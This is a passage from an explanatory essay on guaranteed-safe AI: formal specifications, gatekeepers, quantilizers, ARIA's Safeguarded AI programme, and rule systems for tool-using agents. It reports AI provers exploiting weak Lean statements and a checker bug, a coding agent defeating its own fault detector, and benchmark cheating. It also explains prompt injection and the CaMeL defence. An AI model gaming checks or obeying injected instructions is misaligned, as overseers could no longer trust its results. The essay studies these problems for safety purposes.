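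In another example from Cross and colleagues, an AI controls two railway switches. It agrees with people about the value of three of the four possible settings, but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. With more switches, agreement on almost every setting would not help either if the AI ranked a crash highest. These results show that disastrous goals exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that one of their constructions is not very natural.

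The railway example also shows an advantage of a gatekeeper. If the specification forbids crashes, the gatekeeper blocks the fourth setting however highly the AI ranks it. Whoever writes the specification has to rule out crashes explicitly, but doesn't have to assign the right value to every setting.

### Limits on the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications to be bounded, meaning that an AI can satisfy them completely. This removes the pressure of an open-ended rule, but the robot could still topple the shelf, because it does so to deliver quickly and a bound on the safety specification doesn't change that aim. The hospital would have to bound the task too, for instance by asking for delivery within 20 minutes. Even a bounded task can create pressure if the AI keeps trying to make success more certain. A participant in the LessWrong discussion suspects that an AI credited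 for at most ten paperclips a day would wipe out all life to protect its future production.

A better task would require delivery within 20 minutes with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Once a plan met that standard, the robot would gain nothing by toppling the shelf. It would also have no reason to avoid toppling it, so the outcome would depend on how the robot chooses among plans that meet the standard. The drawback is that the hospital gives up any delivery faster than it asked for.

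If a conservative specification, which forbids more than it needs to, were sufficient for safety, the AI's skill at searching for gaps wouldn't matter. But it is hard to know whether a specification is sufficient. A rule that a robot must never touch anyone looks conservative, but the robot could obey it and still topple a shelf onto someone.

The hospital could go further and forbid the robot to touch anything except the floor, its package and its charging dock. This would rule out touching the shelf, along with many other accidents that nobody listed. But it would also stop the robot from pushing open a door or pressing a lift button, and the robot could still carry an infection on its wheels.

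An imperfect conservative rule can still help. Suppose it reduces the share of harmful plans from one in a million to one in ten billion. An AI that searches ten million plans has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a harmful one, but an AI that searches ten trillion will find 1,000 on average. A specification strict enough for this year's AI may therefore be too loose for a later one, even if the hospital and the robot's task stay the same.

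Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a very strict version, in which the robot must keep every omitted feature exactly as it was. If its goal also ranks the remaining features as people do, every gain for the robot is a gain for people. Weld and Etzioni's softbot followed a similar rule, but only for conditions that someone had listed. To follow the rule for everything omitted, a robot would have to avoid affecting many features that nobody has identified, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

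### Limits on the proposer

Cross and colleagues would rather limit how hard the AI optimises, and they suggest using quantilizers, which Taylor introduced in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the available plans and picks one at random from a top fraction, such as the best 1 per cent. If one plan in a million is harmful, then even if every harmful plan ranks in the best 1 per cent, the chance of picking one is at most one in 10,000. Better ranking cannot raise this limit. The drawback is that the hospital usually gets a good plan instead of the best one.

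A quantilizer gives this protection only if the AI chooses this way, whereas guaranteed safe AI is supposed to work without assumptions about the AI. The gatekeeper could make the random choice itself, but it would then need a trusted program to generate the plans, because an untrusted AI could fill the list with harmful ones.

Restricting what the AI can output is simpler. If the robot may only choose among ten mapped routes, people can examine all ten and see that none involves a shelf. If it may choose among ten movements at each of 30 steps, there are 10³⁰ possible plans, too many for anyone to examine. Shortening the plans to five steps leaves 100,000, which a computer can easily simulate one by one. But a robot that makes many short plans could loosen the shelf during one and knock it over during the next.

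Such restrictions limit an AI's usefulness much more in some tasks than in others. A robot restricted to ten routes will never find a new one, but an AI that can output only mathematical proofs may still do very valuable work.

People can also correct the AI as it runs. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people can replace the robot's goal at regular intervals. In the worst case, where the robot may destroy any amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain, the best policy is to switch it off immediately. The result is better if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't interfere with their ability to change its goal. People can then keep giving it a goal made up of whatever matters most to them at the time, relative to the resources it requires, and each step is an improvement. Expiring approvals similarly let a hospital add a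 clause about shelves, but only after someone has noticed the problem.

A formal specification with a gatekeeper therefore reduces the third weakness but does not remove it. If the world model is right, the AI cannot exceed the limit on a harm named in the specification, however much it would gain by doing so. Under Bostrom's direct specification of a goal, by contrast, a mistake in the goal determined everything the AI pursued. Harms left out of the specification are still possible, and they become more likely as the AI gets better at searching and as its task rewards them more. The restrictions that reduce this danger most, such as allowing only a short list of routes, also rule out much of what an inventive AI could contribute.

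### How AI systems treat flawed formal targets

Theorem proving gives a gatekeeper nearly ideal conditions. People write a theorem in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, an AI prover looks for a proof, and a small checker accepts or rejects that proof. But if the formal theorem is easier than the problem people had in mind, the prover can prove the theorem without solving that problem.

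In November 2025, an AI prover found a gap in the formal statement of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 in an online collection. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, told a forum of Lean users that Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, had solved the problem by itself. Within an hour, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first needed to confirm that the formal statement was correct. According to Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, the statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until the prover found a trivial proof.

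A similar case involved vague wording more than a loophole. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the first AI proof settled one reading of the published problem, but nobody knew whether that reading was the right one. Participants on the problem's forum then agreed on the intended version, and an AI solved that too.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic tools on 13 versions of five widely used collections of Lean problems. The tools raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases they proved that something was wrong. These figures are not error rates, because many problems appear in several versions and a warning may be a false alarm. Some of the mistakes resemble the specification of sorting that accepted an empty list. One theorem's assumptions contradicted each other, so anything followed from them. Other theorems went wrong because Lean's subtraction of natural numbers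 stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0.

Such faults can lower or raise provers' scores. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 unprovable statements, one prover went from solving none of them to solving three, and another went from none to two. Correcting statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. The provers could therefore prove some of the flawed statements more easily than the intended ones, though this does not show that they were looking for flaws.

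There is also some evidence that AI systems exploit the checking software. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) and Ammanamanchi and colleagues both report that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used a fault in an older version of Lean to pass, and *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) lists other ways to pass without proving the intended theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. The three proofs they cite are weak evidence for such a broad claim, but the coding agent that defeated its own fault detector adds some support.

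An AI may also satisfy the letter of a request while being helpful. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², although the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to translate that argument into a Lean proof that Lean would accept. The model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, which met the checkable part of the request but did not translate the argument.

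Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the written paper is stronger than the corresponding Lean theorem. They claim only that the Lean check does not establish every step in the paper, not that the paper is wrong.

The evidence outside mathematics is less clear. Faulty programs passed many of the AI-written specifications that Wang and colleagues tested, but the faults predated the specifications, so no AI had searched for the gaps. METR, which measures the abilities of AI models, reported in June 2026 that the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted cheating, which means cheating was common enough to affect the result.

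Benchmark designers have adopted several of the limits described above. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses only conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, partly to reduce the risk of stating them wrongly. For Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom reviewed each statement that an AI had translated into Lean. A separate program confirms that a submission proves exactly the intended formal statement, using only permitted axioms. The benchmark still relies on human reviewers to check that the formal statement has the right meaning.

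An AI's ability to find gaps can also help the people who write specifications. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that AI provers have revealed several errors in the Erdős collection, including a missing assumption and a condition on the wrong variable. Before using its robot, a hospital could ask an AI to search for plans that meet the specification but have bad results. The search might reveal the problem with the shelf, and the hospital could add a clause about it. But a harmful plan that meets the specification may look ordinary, unlike a trivial proof of a famous open problem, which immediately makes mathematicians suspicious. People would have to simulate the plans and check what happens to everyone in the building, not only whether the robot hits them. They would also have to rely on the testing AI to search properly and report what it finds.

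## What has been built in Safeguarded AI and in formal rules for language-model agents

ARIA has been trying since mid-2024 to turn guaranteed safe AI into working tools. Its programme, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. The plans have changed a great deal, and ARIA has published its reasons for most of the changes.

### Three doubts and a sample specification

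In the first thesis, Dalrymple gave each of the programme's three parts a sceptical claim to disprove.

| Part | The claim | The planned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool with which experts who are not mathematicians write models and specifications |
| Machine learning | Training an AI that provably meets a specification would not pay | A trained controller that has proven safety bounds and outperforms uncertified ones in simulation |
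| Applications | Nobody would use such systems | An organisation that runs one in production |

He wanted a demonstration in at least one field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain. Scientists should already understand the field and be able to measure it, and its behaviour should not be too sensitive to starting conditions. These criteria are sensible for a first attempt, but they favour the fields where a world model is easiest to write, so success with a grid would have been weak evidence that the approach could work for chatbots or medicines.

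Dalrymple's larger hope was an international agreement to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. In his simplified game-theoretic model, whether rival developers would accept such a restriction depends on how long it lasts and how much they can earn in the meantime. He aimed for a restriction that would last less than 15 years and still allow more than 5 per cent of the value that unrestricted AI could produce.

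The thesis also contains a sample specification. In words, it reads:

P(some person is harmed if the AI acts, and the same person is not harmed if the AI does nothing) < 0.0001.

Chance events are the same in both cases, so the formula isolates the AI's contribution. Like Weld and Etzioni's softbot, an AI under this rule has no duty to prevent harm. The formula also has the weakness of the but-for test, which could matter a great deal on an electricity grid. If "doing nothing" means a blackout that injures hundreds of people, the controller could injure those same people in some other way without breaking the rule. Dalrymple offered the formula only as an example. A better baseline, such as the present human operators, would avoid this problem, though someone would still have to choose the baseline.

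### Why the programme changed course

ARIA spread its early funding across many teams. It lists 22 theory projects, which together are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for models, specifications and proofs. ARIA also chose six teams to study how specifications could reflect social values. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams joined the applications part.

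A single award of £18 million was meant to fund the machine-learning part, in which one non-profit organisation would adapt leading AI models to write world models, search for proofs, and train controllers that were easy to verify. Dalrymple wanted this work kept secure because it could make AI easier to misuse, since a method for making an AI provably satisfy any specification also works for a harmful one.

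ARIA cancelled that award in November 2025, after paying for a first phase in which up to five teams could prepare full proposals. Dalrymple explained why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements showed the same trend. He now thought ordinary models would soon acquire many of the abilities the award was meant to develop. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected none of the applicants.

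His forecast is convincing for proof search, which AI companies have their own reasons to improve, but less so for controllers that are easy to verify. A company that sells a general-purpose model has little reason to make its network easier to verify, so this part of the 2024 plan may not happen by default.

ARIA then cancelled the second round of applications in physical systems. It had wanted to show that offering AI through a gatekeeper would be much less risky than through a general chat service. That plan relied on the possibility that developers would not make the most dangerous models openly available, and ARIA says the pace of progress has falsified this hypothesis. The reasoning is partly sound, because a gatekeeper gives little protection against someone who can take a refused request to an unguarded model. But it can still protect a hospital or a grid operator that wants to limit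 its own AI, which was the other purpose of the cancelled round.

By the end of April 2026, Dalrymple had handed the programme to Ammann after almost three years and become its technical advisor. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents this as an example of the agency's policy of appointing directors for fixed terms. In the interview, Dalrymple still saw proofs as a safeguard, but he had changed his estimate of how soon AI would transform society and wanted results in fields where people could learn from their mistakes quickly.

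In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million to tools. She also aims to make society more resilient rather than hoping for an agreement on gatekeepers, which she considers less likely to come in time. The 2024 plan would have used proofs to restrict what a powerful AI could do, whereas the new plan uses them to protect the systems that such an AI, or a person using one, might attack.

Ammann also lists as an open question whether leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, an issue that had little place in the original argument. The programme now relies on large numbers of AI agents to write the models, specifications and software as well as the proofs. A proof checker makes it unnecessary to trust an AI's proofs, but it cannot make an uncooperative agent do the rest of that work properly.

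### Cybersecurity first

The toolkit is meant to let people combine several kinds of mathematical model and store the results in a database designed for AI agents. The database could require a proof before it accepts an entry, so every theorem in it would be true if the checker and the axioms were sound. Dalrymple also expects AI companies to train their models on the toolkit's problems. He argues that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. This is true of the program being checked, but a proof does not help if the theorem is too weak, as happened when provers found easy versions of Erdős problems.

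ARIA's first applications are in cybersecurity. In its May 2026 call for proposals, ARIA argues against Bostrom's first weakness, incomplete coverage, by considering "pure cyber" attacks, which work only by sending bits through wires to code running on hardware. ARIA argues that the ways to carry out such attacks are limited, so people can in principle describe them completely. If engineers specify everything a program may do and prove that it does nothing else, attackers have no unspecified behavior to exploit.

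The definition excludes phishing, faulty configuration, compromised suppliers and physical leaks. ARIA cites estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave most of the cost untouched. Even the hardware is hard to describe completely, as the faults in seL4's assumptions about cache operations show. ARIA proposes extending proofs down through the compiled program to the processor, but acknowledges that many processors have only prose manuals, some of them ambiguous.

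ARIA offered £20 million in the call and later announced eight projects with £22 million. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call sets out an eight-week cycle:

1. For six weeks, each team builds a component and proves that it meets a declared specification, under a declared list of possible attacks.
2. For one week, an independent "red team", which has been able to watch the work throughout, tries to break the component.
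3. In the last week, the builders study the red team's report and choose a new target.

ARIA justifies the red team by noting that the specification may be incomplete, the list of attacks may omit a real one, and the trusted base may contain a false assumption. Because a firewall that breaks in a test harms nobody, the cycle provides the trial and error that Bostrom thought the rules for a superintelligence would lack.

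The projects are scheduled to start on 1 September 2026 and end in November 2027, which is enough time for about eight cycles. The first week of attacks would fall in mid-October 2026, so the most important results are still to come. ARIA opened another round of applications on 4 September, with decisions due by the end of November.

The results so far are mostly groundwork. Seven of the 22 theory projects had closed by August 2026. SAILS, a project on medicine supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and identified the most promising uses for guaranteed AI. Its team is now working with companies to build and test such systems.

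The case for expecting faster progress comes mainly from outside the programme. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications supplied by people. For each one, AI models had to write a program and a proof that the program met the specification. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean, three languages for verified programming.

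Ammann gives another example in the SoTA Letters piece *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. A team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a very widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. Users care about this property most, but a program that copies every file without compressing it also has it. Users would soon notice that the files weren't shrinking, but a similar gap in a firewall's specification might stay hidden until an attacker found it.

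### What cheap proofs leave to people

Ammann concludes in her thesis that as AI makes proofs faster and cheaper to produce, the trusted base "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people need to audit these most carefully.

Automating proofs may also remove an unplanned check on specifications. The people who verified seL4 found many mistakes in their own descriptions of the kernel, partly because they spent years working through the details. An AI that finishes a proof overnight may report that a specification is impossible to meet, but if the specification is too weak, the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to re-examine the specification.

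Ammann wants tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and point them to the decisions only they can make. Lahiri's report on TiCoder supports this approach, since developers were much better at judging programs when they could see concrete examples. It is unknown whether the approach would work for a specification thousands of lines long.

Auditing a specification can reveal what it permits but not how much risk is acceptable. Ammann writes that the people affected by decisions about acceptable risk should see those decisions as legitimate. She wants procedures in which varied groups deliberate about risk, and mathematical bargaining methods that combine their preferences even when those are only partly known.

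The choice of method can determine the result. Suppose a hospital is considering three limits on the chance that its delivery robot hits someone during a trip. Patients bear most of the risk, while staff gain most from faster deliveries. The table gives each group's benefit compared with having no robot. (The figures are invented.)

| Limit | Patients | Staff | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
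| 0.1% | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.2% | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

The 0.5 per cent limit gives the largest total benefit but gives patients very little. John Nash's bargaining solution multiplies the groups' benefits instead of adding them, and the product is largest at 0.2 per cent. The units in which each group measures its benefit do not affect this choice, but someone still has to decide who counts as a group (this table leaves out visitors, for example) and what happens if the groups fail to agree.

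Ammann hopes for specifications close to what the affected publics "would endorse on reflection", which is much like Bostrom's indirect normativity. The specification would still be direct, because the verifier would check an explicit text, but its writers would get the content from a procedure instead of from their own judgement.

### Rules for agents that use tools

Other researchers have been writing formal rules for language-model agents, which people already use. These agents are language models that can call tools, for instance to run commands, send emails or transfer money. Ordinary software can inspect each call before it takes effect, so a simple gatekeeper suits these agents well.

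Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun (2025) designed a small rule language for this purpose in *AgentSpec*. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. Weld and Etzioni's rule about backups could look like this:

- Trigger: the agent is about to run a command that deletes a file.
- Check: the file is not on the backup tape.
- Enforcement: stop the agent.

A rule can stop the agent, leave the decision to the user, carry out a different action or make the language model reconsider. Users or developers write the rules and the short programs that evaluate each check. When a trigger occurs, the software evaluates the check in milliseconds and applies the enforcement if the check is true.

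In tests, the rules prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe executions by agents that write code and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots. They also kept self-driving cars within the traffic laws in every scenario. The researchers then had OpenAI's o1 model write rules. For the household robots, about 96 per cent of the actions flagged by the o1 rules were hazardous, but the rules caught about 71 per cent of the hazards. The o1 rules also identified 87 per cent of the risky code and kept the cars within the law in five of eight scenarios.

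These results come from tests and are not proven limits. If each unsafe command has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting past the rules, an agent that attempts 20 has an 88 per cent chance of completing at least one. The rules also have Bostrom's first weakness in its original form, because each covers only the events its author listed. An agent that emptied a file instead of deleting it would not trigger the backup rule, which is the same loophole as in Weld and Etzioni's version.

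Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) obtained a stronger guarantee for a narrower problem in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in text the agent will read, such as an email that tells it to forward the user's files. Their system, CaMeL, works as follows:

1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. It never reads the emails or web pages.
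2. A second language model reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, such as an address. It cannot call any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a security policy, which developers write as ordinary code. A policy might allow the agent to email a document only to people who already have permission to read it.

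If the interpreter works correctly, the hidden instruction cannot add a step to the program, however the attacker words it, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the instruction. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as handling email and bank payments, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with this protection, while an undefended agent completed 84 per cent.

CaMeL's guarantee covers the flow of control and data, but not the truth of the content. A dishonest web page can still make the agent give its user a false summary. CaMeL also follows a harmful request from the user unless a policy forbids one of the tool calls.

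### How far this is from the 2024 plan

Neither CaMeL nor *AgentSpec* has a world model. CaMeL's policies restrict where data may go, and most of *AgentSpec*'s rules cover a single action in a known setting. Such rules are practical because checking an email's recipient doesn't require predicting what the recipient will do. But without a world model, neither system can prove a limit on the probability that an AI's actions harm someone, which is what Dalrymple wanted in 2024. ARIA's cybersecurity projects avoid much of the difficulty of building a world model because most of what they need to model is a computer system.

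Gatekeepers for AI agents exist, and AI is making proofs easier to produce, but combining a broad specification, a model of people and their surroundings, and a numerical guarantee is still a research aim. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also presents it as one.

Tegmark has proposed making quantitative safety bounds a legal requirement. Under such a law, a company could not gain an advantage over its competitors by skipping the proof. Safeguarded AI lost that assurance when voluntary agreement on gatekeepers came to seem less likely. The law would also put the burden of showing that a system is safe on its developer.

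However, a legal limit would only be as meaningful as the specification and world model behind the number. A developer who could choose both might satisfy a very strict limit by leaving out the most likely kinds of harm, so a regulator would have to approve the specification and world model too. According to Ammann, the regulator also needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system the company actually runs.

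Engineers could probably meet such a requirement for narrow systems like a braking controller. Nobody can yet calculate a credible bound for a general-purpose AI that talks to millions of people, so the law would effectively ban such systems until somebody can. The more dangerous someone thinks those systems are, the more likely they are to see the ban as the proposal's main attraction rather than a defect.
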